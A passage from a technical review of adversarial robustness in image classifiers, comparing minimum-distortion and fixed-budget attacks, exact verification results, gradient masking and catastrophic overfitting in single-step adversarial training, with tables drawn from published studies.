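| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. In ℓ2, the combinations found errors that AutoAttack missed. The most striking case was one ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In ℓ∞, at the standard budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger.

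The comparison over the whole curve favours the new method. The greedy algorithm maximises the same score used in the comparison, and the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the combinations. AutoAttack also returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and draw straight lines between the results. The comparison at a single budget favours AutoAttack, which attacks exactly that budget, while the combinations have to cover the whole curve. I would give the single-budget comparison more weight in judging whether AutoAttack misses errors at its own budget, and its answer depends on the norm.

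The attacks also differ in how many queries they need. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries on the 13 defences. It used the fewest on those with almost no robustness, where its first attack left few inputs for the others to attack. For one budget, AutoAttack usually needs fewer queries than the 12,000-query combination, but the combination produces the whole curve in one run. The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot fairly test a defence that obscures them. AutoAttack includes Square, which does not use gradients, for such cases.

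The ℓ∞ combination gives 7,500 of its 12,000 queries to APGD_min, a fixed-budget attack adapted to vary its budget, and the rest to FMN and PDPGD. The algorithm could choose freely among minimum-distortion attacks, and it assigned most of the queries to a descendant of PGD. An attack's strength therefore depends on the solver and its settings (the loss, step sizes, restarts and number of queries), not on which of the two problems it solves. If FMN beats a 20-step PGD at the training budget, an evaluator should run a well-tuned APGD with as many queries as FMN before attributing the difference to the fixed budget.

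## Does training at a fixed budget move the nearest adversarial example further away?

Attacks need larger changes to fool an adversarially trained network than an ordinary one. Training may have moved adversarial examples further from the images, or it may have left them in place and made them harder to find. Attacks alone can't show which happened, because they give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Exact verification can, but only for small networks. For large ones, the best available evidence is whether attacks that search in different ways find adversarial examples at similar distances.

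Adversarial training with a multi-step attack such as PGD moves the nearest adversarial example further away when the test uses the same norm, though not always as far as the training budget.

### Exact distances on a very small network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained one MNIST classifier normally and a second version with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The classifier had 24 units in each hidden layer and about 20,000 weights, and it labelled 97% of digits correctly. It had to be this small because the verifier, Reluplex, could handle only a few hundred units.

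Reluplex works on networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It writes the network as linear equations plus one constraint for each ReLU. Given an image, a wrong class and a distance, it either proves that no change up to that distance produces the wrong class, or returns a change that does. To find the size of the smallest change that produces the wrong class, Carlini and colleagues started with the range from zero to the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to halve the range until it was narrower than 0.001. This takes six halvings if the attack finds a change of size 0.042.

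They did this for ten test digits and each of the nine wrong classes, so there were 90 searches per network. Many ran out of time. In ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. These are the results for the 35 searches that finished on both:

| Network | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
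| Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |

The mean exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is 4.2 times larger after adversarial training. No future attack can change this result for these cases, because the exact distances don't depend on how well an attack searches.

The distances found by the attack grew by almost the same factor, 4.3. On average, the exact distance was 12% shorter than the attack's on the ordinary network and 11% shorter on the adversarially trained one, so training had not made the errors harder for this attack to find. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the network had not merely adapted to the attack used in training.

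In many cases the attack's error was much larger than the average, with the exact distance 30% or 40% shorter than the one the attack found. For a digit 9 on the trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter. The gradient had first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack settled on a more distant one. A small initial step towards the nearest example fixed this, but random initial steps did not help much, so random restarts would not have been a reliable fix.

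The factor of 4.2 probably overstates the typical gain because, on the ordinary network, Reluplex mostly finished the searches where an adversarial example was close to the input. The mean distance found by the attack was 0.042 on the 38 searches that finished and about 0.078 on the other 52. If the unfinished searches are included using the best distance known when time ran out, the mean over all 90 is 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. This figure mixes exact distances with upper bounds, so it is an estimate rather than a proven gain.

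These are also distances to a chosen wrong class, whereas the nearest-error distance d*(x) is the smallest of an image's nine distances. The average over all nine could rise without the smallest one rising as much. In seven of the 35 cases, training brought the error closer, by 12.8% on average. This reduces d*(x) only if the chosen class was already the nearest one or became the nearest.

The distances are also smaller than the 0.3 budget that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. If Carlini and colleagues kept that value, the mean exact distance on the trained network (0.193 over the 81 finished searches) is well inside the training budget. The mean distance to the nearest wrong class would be shorter still. So training moved the errors much further away but left some inside the budget. The network may have been too small, since Carlini and colleagues describe adversarial training as effective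 for networks with sufficient capacity.

### How many errors PGD misses

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, fixed the budget and counted the test digits that had an adversarial example within it. They could then compare the true count with the number PGD found.

Their verifier turns the question into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It first works out a range for the input of every ReLU, from l to u, that holds for every allowed change to the image. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases its output is a linear function of its input. Otherwise the verifier adds a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on, and links the input s to the output t:

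$$t \ge s, \qquad t \ge 0, \qquad t \le s - l(1-a), \qquad t \le u\,a, \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

Suppose the input lies between −1 and 3. If a is 1, the first and third constraints force t = s. If a is 0, the second and fourth force t = 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A solver then either finds an adversarial example, meaning an image within the budget on which some wrong class scores higher than the correct one, or proves that none exists.

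How hard the problem is to solve depends mainly on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning they could be either on or off. Tjeng and colleagues tested two adversarially trained MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The smaller one has two fully connected layers and 400 ReLUs, about 55 of which were undecided for a typical digit. The larger one is convolutional and has 4,804 ReLUs, about 546 of which were undecided. The solver averaged 3.7 seconds per digit on the smaller network and 136 seconds on the larger one, with a limit of 1,200 seconds.

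| Network | Training budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.15 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | between 4.21% and 7.21% |

For the fully connected network, the verifier resolved all 10,000 test digits. True robust accuracy is 90.26%, and the PGD estimate was 90.97%, about 0.7 points too high. The network correctly classifies 572 digits that some change within the budget would make it misclassify. PGD found such a change for 501 of them and missed the other 71, about one in eight.

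This network was trained at 0.15 and tested at 0.1, an easier test than one at the training budget. The convolutional network was trained and tested at 0.1. The verifier found errors on at least 11 digits that PGD had missed, but it ran out of time on 3% of the digits, so the 95.9% robust accuracy measured with PGD could be almost exact or as much as 3.1 points too high.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped digits by the exact distance to their nearest error and ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest error was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget. PGD succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an error, and fewer starting points are likely to lead to one when the nearest error is just inside the budget.

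Tjeng and colleagues ran this experiment on four networks with certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. The networks had the same architecture but different training budgets. At each network's training budget, PGD underestimated the true error by 0.3 points for the network trained at 0.1, 1.1 points at 0.2, 3.1 points at 0.3 and 9.8 points at 0.4. Adversarial training may behave differently. However, they point out that a network could look robust to PGD if training placed its errors just inside the budget, and training against PGD does not directly prevent this because it penalises only the errors that PGD finds.

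### Large networks at a single budget

For large networks, the test is whether other attacks find errors that PGD missed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and used it to re-measure the robustness of published networks. They also report results for each attack separately, so FAB, the only minimum-distortion attack in the set, can be compared with the others.

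The table gives robust accuracy for networks from Mądry et al., Engstrom et al., and Rice et al., all of which used forms of PGD training. Croce and Hein took the figures in the "reported" column from the original publications.

| Network and budget | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
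| Engstrom, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.29% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 49.25% |
| Rice, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 53.42% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 33.38% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 70.11% | 69.62% | 69.24% | 69.46% | 69.24% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | 35.09% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| Mądry, MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.50% |

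The published figures were too high by between 0.9 and 6.8 points. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues the drop is 3.0 points. (Their paper gave 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, which would make the drop 1.8 points, but its accuracy on unaltered images also differs slightly, so the two figures may come from different versions of the network.)

FAB contributed almost nothing to these corrections. The gap between targeted APGD and AutoAttack is what the other three attacks, including FAB, added in total, and it is at most 0.24 points on the six CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. So FAB found errors within the budget that targeted APGD had missed on at most about one image in 400.

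On the network by Rice and colleagues, FAB gives a robust accuracy 3.2 points lower than APGD with cross-entropy, and targeted APGD gives one 3.6 points lower. Targeted APGD has the same fixed budget as APGD with cross-entropy, so the weakness was in the cross-entropy attack's loss function and lack of targets. An evaluator without the targeted APGD result could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had learned to resist fixed-budget attacks but remained weak against minimum-distortion ones.

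The MNIST network is an exception, with FAB more than five points behind AutoAttack and targeted APGD two points behind. Square, the random search that uses no gradients, accounts for nearly all of the difference and reaches 88.56% by itself. Both kinds of gradient-based attack therefore missed some errors on this network, a mild sign of gradient masking.

These scores are from 2020, and later networks have scored much higher. The highest robust accuracy among that study's ℓ2 CIFAR-10 networks was 72.91% at a budget of 0.5. A 2021 network by Rebuffi and colleagues reaches 82.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. It is available through RobustBench, a public benchmark and library of robust classifiers.

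### FAB against a well-tuned PGD

In their earlier paper on FAB, Croce and Hein compared it with PGD. For each dataset, they tested an ordinary network, one trained with PGD in ℓ∞ and one trained with PGD in ℓ2, each at five budgets per norm. They tuned PGD's step size on several networks and budgets, and gave PGD 1.5 times as many iterations as FAB because each FAB iteration needs more passes through the network.

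Averaged over all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 cases in ℓ∞, robust accuracy was 46.1% under PGD and 45.5% under FAB, each with 100 restarts. The gap was much larger in ℓ2, with 44.9% under PGD and 35.6% under FAB. However, the ℓ2 average includes the MNIST network trained in ℓ∞, and Croce and Hein attribute PGD's difficulties in that case to gradient masking. We therefore can't use the ℓ2 average to judge how well PGD does against a network trained and tested in the same norm.

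The results on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, are more informative. They cover 15 cases in each norm, and in five of those the network was adversarially trained in that same norm.

| Norm | Mean robust accuracy, PGD | Mean robust accuracy, FAB | PGD's largest gap to the best attack | FAB's largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 26.9% | 27.8% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
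| ℓ2 | 31.8% | 33.2% | 0.6 points | 3.4 points |

The two right-hand columns cover every case, including the five with matching norms. In those five, FAB never beat PGD by more than 0.4 points in ℓ∞ or 0.6 points in ℓ2. These networks were not much more robust to PGD than to FAB, although they were trained against PGD.

The corresponding maximum gaps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are much larger. In ℓ∞, PGD was up to 10.7 points behind the best attack and FAB up to 17.1 points behind. Both attacks can therefore fail on particular networks, even though their averages are close. FAB's clearest advantage on CIFAR-10 was speed. With 100 restarts on 1,000 images, it covered all five budgets in one run of 12,093 seconds, while PGD took five runs totaling 31,900 seconds.

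### Distances on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy at one budget doesn't show how far the errors moved. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured ℓ2 distances on two ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet-50. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training. These are the median distances:

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
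| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1.10 | 6.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 | 5.6 |
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.4 |

The four best attacks search quite differently, but their median distances for the trained network all fall between 0.80 and 0.85. On the MNIST network with certified training described earlier, median distances ranged from 1.26 to 5.31 across attacks. If adversarial training had hidden the errors on ImageNet, the best attacks would probably show a similar spread.

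A weak attack can understate the gain from training as well as overstate it. DeepFool's median distance is 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network but only 1.7 times on the trained one, so the ratio of the trained network's median to the ordinary network's is half as large with DeepFool as with SuperDeepFool.

According to the paper's appendix, the network was adversarially trained in ℓ2 and comes from the robustness library, a collection of code and trained networks by Engstrom and colleagues. The table therefore counts as same-norm evidence. The appendix does not give the training budget, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether 0.80 is within it.

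In the AutoAttack table, the ℓ2 ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues classified 55.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 28.3% under attack at a budget of 3. About half of the correctly classified images therefore had no known adversarial example within a distance of 3, so the median distance for all correctly classified images should be close to 3, not 0.80.

The two results would fit the same network if the median covers all images and counts misclassified ones as distance zero. The median would then be the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. A straight line from 55.3% at budget 0 to 28.3% at budget 3 crosses 50% at about 0.6, not far from the median of 0.80. In that case, only about a tenth of the correctly classified images are within 0.80 of an error, and most are much further away. Alternatively, the two papers may have used different networks, with different training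 budgets. Either way, the trained network shows a large gain over the ordinary one, but 0.80 is not a reliable estimate of the distance at which its protection typically ends.

On CIFAR-10 the budget is easier to determine. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also attacked a network by Augustin and colleagues. Croce and Hein had listed this network among those trained for ℓ2 robustness and tested it at a budget of 0.5. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.91%, the highest ℓ2 figure of 2020 mentioned above. Since the network still classified more than half of the test images correctly at 0.5, a minimum-distortion attack should find a median distance above that. SuperDeepFool, with a final search along the line back to the original image, found a median of 0.91, and ALMA, FMN, DDN and FAB found medians between 0.93 and 1.03. On an ordinary network with a different architecture, the same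 version of SuperDeepFool found a median of 0.09.

The two kinds of attack give consistent results for this network. Its typical nearest known adversarial example is about ten times further away than the ordinary network's, and well beyond the test budget. For another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, the SuperDeepFool paper gives a median of 0.65 in one table and 1.04 in another. It doesn't state the training norm for either figure, so neither can be used as evidence about attacks in the same norm as training.

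### What happened when SuperDeepFool replaced targeted APGD

One result seems to disagree with all this. As described earlier, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool inside AutoAttack, and the measured robust accuracy of two networks fell by about four points. If the fall is real, a minimum-distortion attack found many errors within the budget that strong fixed-budget attacks had missed. The results for all six adversarially trained networks and one ordinary network, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, were as follows:

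| Network, as labelled in the paper | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | With SuperDeepFool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi | 95.7% | 82.3% | 82.1% | −0.2 |
| Sehwag | 90.3% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0 |
| Gowal | 89.4% | 63.4% | 62.2% | −1.2 |
| Rice (first) | 88.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | +0.8 |
| Rice (second) | 89.05% | 66.4% | 62.5% | −3.9 |
| Ding | 88.02% | 67.6% | 63.4% | −4.2 |
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

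The two networks with large falls probably weren't trained at a fixed budget. The second network labelled "Rice" matches one by Rony and colleagues in Croce and Hein's results, with the same accuracy without attack and, after rounding, the same accuracy under AutoAttack. Rony and colleagues trained theirs on examples from DDN, a minimum-distortion attack. The last network comes from Ding and colleagues, whose method aims to directly increase each image's distance to the decision boundary. The other four adversarially trained networks changed by between −1.2 and +0.8 points.

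The size of the falls is also doubtful. In the 1,000-image comparison mentioned earlier, which used the same budget, SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD differed on only a handful of images. If a handful means ten, swapping one for the other could change robust accuracy by at most one point, and the three attacks that both versions share could only reduce that difference. Falls of 3.9 and 4.2 points would mean about 40 images in every 1,000. Both results could be true if the comparison used one of the networks whose robust accuracy barely changed, but the paper doesn't name the network.

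The baseline for the Ding network may also be wrong. The paper lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 67.6%, the same figure as for the first Rice network. Croce and Hein measured 66.09% for a network by Ding and colleagues that has the same accuracy on unaltered images. If 66.09% is the right baseline, the drop is 2.7 points rather than 4.2.

For the first Rice network, Croce and Hein measured 67.97% under FAB alone, but the modified test gives 68.4%. The modified test still includes FAB, so its result can't be higher than FAB's alone on the same images with the same settings. This suggests that the two columns were measured on different images or with different settings.

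Different samples could account for some of this. If the modified test used 1,000 images and the AutoAttack figures came from the full test set of 10,000, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. Chance could then explain a difference of one or two points, but a difference of four would still be unusual.

A real difference of a few points is still possible. The attack combinations of Scionis and colleagues also found ℓ2 errors that AutoAttack had missed. A clean check would be to run all of AutoAttack first and then SuperDeepFool on the images that survive. Any further errors would be ones that AutoAttack had missed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues combined all five attacks, but they put SuperDeepFool first and used the combination to show a gain in speed.

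## When does adversarial training hide the gradient instead of adding robustness?

Most of the networks in the previous section whose minimum adversarial distortion truly increased were trained on multi-step PGD examples. Ten PGD steps take about ten times as much computation as one FGSM step, so researchers have often trained with a single step instead. This can produce a network that resists FGSM but almost no other attack.

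Adversarial training can stop an attack from raising the loss in two ways. It can move the decision boundary until no perturbation within the budget causes an error, or it can bend the loss surface so that the attack misses errors that are still there. The second is gradient masking, which is easier when the attack used in training is weak. To stop FGSM, the gradient only has to point in a misleading direction at the original image, but to stop PGD it has to do so along a whole path from a random starting point.

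### A false minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe this problem for FGSM training, which solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\big].$$

A flexible enough model can bring this loss close to zero by being robust, in which case

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0.$$

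But the loss is just as low if

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where FGSM finds nothing although some change within the budget has a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum.

Adversarial training hid the gradient in a version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, trained by Kurakin and colleagues. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest score, with ℓ∞ budgets up to 16/256. On an ordinary Inception v3, this attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradient no longer pointed towards high loss, although its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network.

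The error rates under different attacks show the same thing. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of unaltered images, and every attack below has a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Error, ordinary network | Error, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
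| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the ordinary network, an attack that uses the network's own gradient beats one borrowed from another network, as it should. On the adversarially trained network, the borrowed attack is stronger. The last row is an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get away from the distorted region around the image. Written for FGSM, it is

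$$x' = x + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big).$$

An attack that takes a random step and then computes one gradient does more damage to the adversarially trained network than an attack that computes two. The random first step was therefore more useful than a first step along the gradient at the image itself.

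Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. Single-step examples computed on it fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, against 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to recognise FGSM examples, those examples should still have fooled other networks, so training had made the attack itself less effective.

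To reduce the masking, Tramèr and colleagues compute some of the training examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so that training cannot weaken those examples. The share of the loss reached by the single-step attack then rose back to 13% or 18%, depending on the set of fixed networks. The classifier also became more robust to attacks computed on networks that were not used in its training. Yet iterative attacks with access to its gradients caused about as many errors as before, so reducing the masking did not by itself move the errors away from the inputs.

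### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can work well for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) saw it at around epoch 13 of a CIFAR-10 run at a budget of 8/255, reported in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped abruptly, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. The same collapse occurred when they trained with one step of DeepFool, so training with a minimum-distortion attack doesn't prevent the collapse if that attack also takes only one step.

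Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked the failure with the ratio

$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on the same images, unaltered}}.$$

An attack that works keeps this ratio above 1. During FGSM training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then fell below 1 after about 2,000 iterations, so the FGSM changes were making the digits easier to classify. During PGD training it rose and levelled off. Vivek and Babu also kept a validation set of FGSM examples made with a separate, ordinary network. The loss on these examples started to rise just as the ratio started to fall.

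Their trained networks show how complete the failure can be. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the figures are accuracies:

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.24% | 11.65% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 99.34% | 89.04% | 0.17% |
| MNIST, PGD | 98.41% | 95.56% | 92.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.09% |
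| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.70% | 53.96% | 47.23% |

The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network is more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so its perturbation can carry information about that label, and the network has apparently learned to use it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a similar idea, grouping catastrophic overfitting with backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger pattern.

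Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in finer detail on CIFAR-10. In a single epoch of FGSM training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A weaker PGD attack, with three steps of 2/255, did not reveal the collapse and gave robust accuracy as high as 86%.

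Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed at 44–46% PGD accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. After the collapse, the same move removed 69–77% of the network's PGD accuracy. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. This extends the account by Tramèr and colleagues, because it suggests that training may reach the degenerate solution even if doing so doesn't lower the loss, as long as it doesn't raise it. The measurements come from one architecture on one dataset.

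Gradient masking has some early signs. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM and PGD reach similar losses early in single-step training and diverge once the loss surface becomes sharply curved near the images. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), attacks lower the loss on a few training images before the collapse. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped, so checking only once per epoch would probably miss the change.

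### Correct at the full step, wrong at a smaller one

FGSM training never checks the points between the original image and the full step. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trace the collapse to this. They found that the decision boundary becomes distorted, so that a network can classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step yet get it wrong after a smaller step in the same direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise describe a new boundary that appears along the FGSM direction and makes small changes more effective. (After a collapse in training with one-step DeepFool, the boundary looks quite different, so this picture does not cover every case.)

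A made-up example with two classes shows what different attacks do here. Let t be the distance moved in the FGSM direction, as a fraction of the budget, and let the lead of the correct class be

$$g(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2.$$

The lead is 1 at both the original image and the full budget, but negative between t = 0.21 and t = 0.79.

| Attack | Values of t it tries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM at the full budget | 1 | No error |
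| Binary search over ε with FGSM, starting at the full budget | 1, 2, 4, … | No error |
| PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget | 0.25, 0.50 | Error at the first step |
| DeepFool | 0.17, 0.208, 0.211, … | Reaches the boundary at 0.21 |

DeepFool approaches the boundary from the original image's side, so it reaches the nearby error instead of jumping past it. FMN and DDN keep shrinking their budgets after a success, which would also lead them back to the near edge of the error region. The binary search misses the error because after a failed attempt it only tries larger budgets. PGD has the same fixed budget as FGSM but finds the error because it takes small steps. So a minimum-distortion attack easily exposes this kind of masking, but so does a competent fixed-budget attack.

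Vivek and Babu measured the effect on real networks with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. These are the mean ℓ2 distances:

| Training | MNIST: DeepFool | MNIST: Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.84 | 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | 1.46 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| PGD | 4.63 | 2.78 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| FGSM with dropout scheduling | 3.69 | 2.32 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

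Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, FGSM training reduced the distance to adversarial examples on both datasets, halving it on MNIST. PGD training multiplied the distance by about 7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on MNIST. DeepFool results alone would have been misleading on CIFAR-10, where the distance measured with DeepFool rose by a quarter after FGSM training. DeepFool relies on the same local gradient that FGSM training distorts, so it can fail much as FGSM does.

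All these networks were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, but both attacks measure distance in ℓ2, so the distances do not directly test robustness within the training budget. PGD-trained MNIST networks can also mask gradients in a norm other than the one used in training. But the change of norm was the same for every training method, and the FGSM- and PGD-trained networks rank in the same order by accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD as they do by ℓ2 distance.

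FGSM training helped somewhat on a third dataset, Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The Carlini-Wagner distance rose from 0.71 to 1.17, and the network scored 83.4% under FGSM but only 16.7% under PGD at a budget of 0.1. PGD training gave a distance of 1.57 and 75.2% accuracy under PGD. A network can therefore gain some distance from FGSM training and still be far less robust than its accuracy under FGSM suggests.

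The last row of the table shows Vivek and Babu's own remedy, dropout, which switches off random units during training. They apply it after every nonlinear layer, start with a high dropout probability (0.5 on CIFAR-10), and reduce it steadily to zero. This makes it harder for the network to overfit to FGSM examples early on. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 45.7% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 47.2% for PGD training, and each epoch took 187 seconds instead of 820.

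### Keeping single-step training stable

Wong and colleagues used early stopping: according to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), they ended training once robustness fell past a threshold. They also started FGSM from a random point. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write this and several related methods in one form,

$$\delta = \psi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big),$$

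where η is random noise, α is the step size and ψ is either a projection or nothing. Random-start FGSM draws each entry of η uniformly from −ε to ε and clips the result back into the budget.

Random starts prevent the problem only at smaller training budgets. De Jorge and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random-start FGSM and tested them at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The network trained at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 46.08%, while the one trained at 12/255 had 0%, even though training with a larger budget should make the 8/255 test easier.

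Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that after a collapse, the gradient at an image no longer lines up with the gradients at points near it. With a linear loss, for which FGSM is exact, the gradient is the same everywhere. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big],$$

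where η is uniform within the budget and λ sets the strength. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In the example with g(t), the slope reverses halfway through the budget. For t drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a quarter of the draws fall beyond that point, so the average penalty is 0.5. For a linear loss it would be 0.

Random-start FGSM failed when the perturbation budget used in training rose from 8/255 to 12/255, but GradAlign did not. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.9% to 73.3%. GradAlign's penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate twice and takes about three times as much compute as FGSM training.

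N-FGSM, the method that de Jorge and colleagues propose, avoids this cost. It adds stronger noise to the image and does not clip afterwards:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-k, k]^d,$$

$$x_{\text{N-FGSM}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x_{\text{aug}}} L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big).$$

By default, N-FGSM sets the noise limit k to 2ε and the step size α to ε. Suppose the budget ε is 8 on the 0–255 scale, the noise on one pixel is +6 and the FGSM step is +8. Random-start FGSM clips the sum from 14 to 8, so the step adds only 2 to the noise. N-FGSM keeps the full step. With its default noise, a pixel can end up as much as 24 away from its original value, three times the budget.

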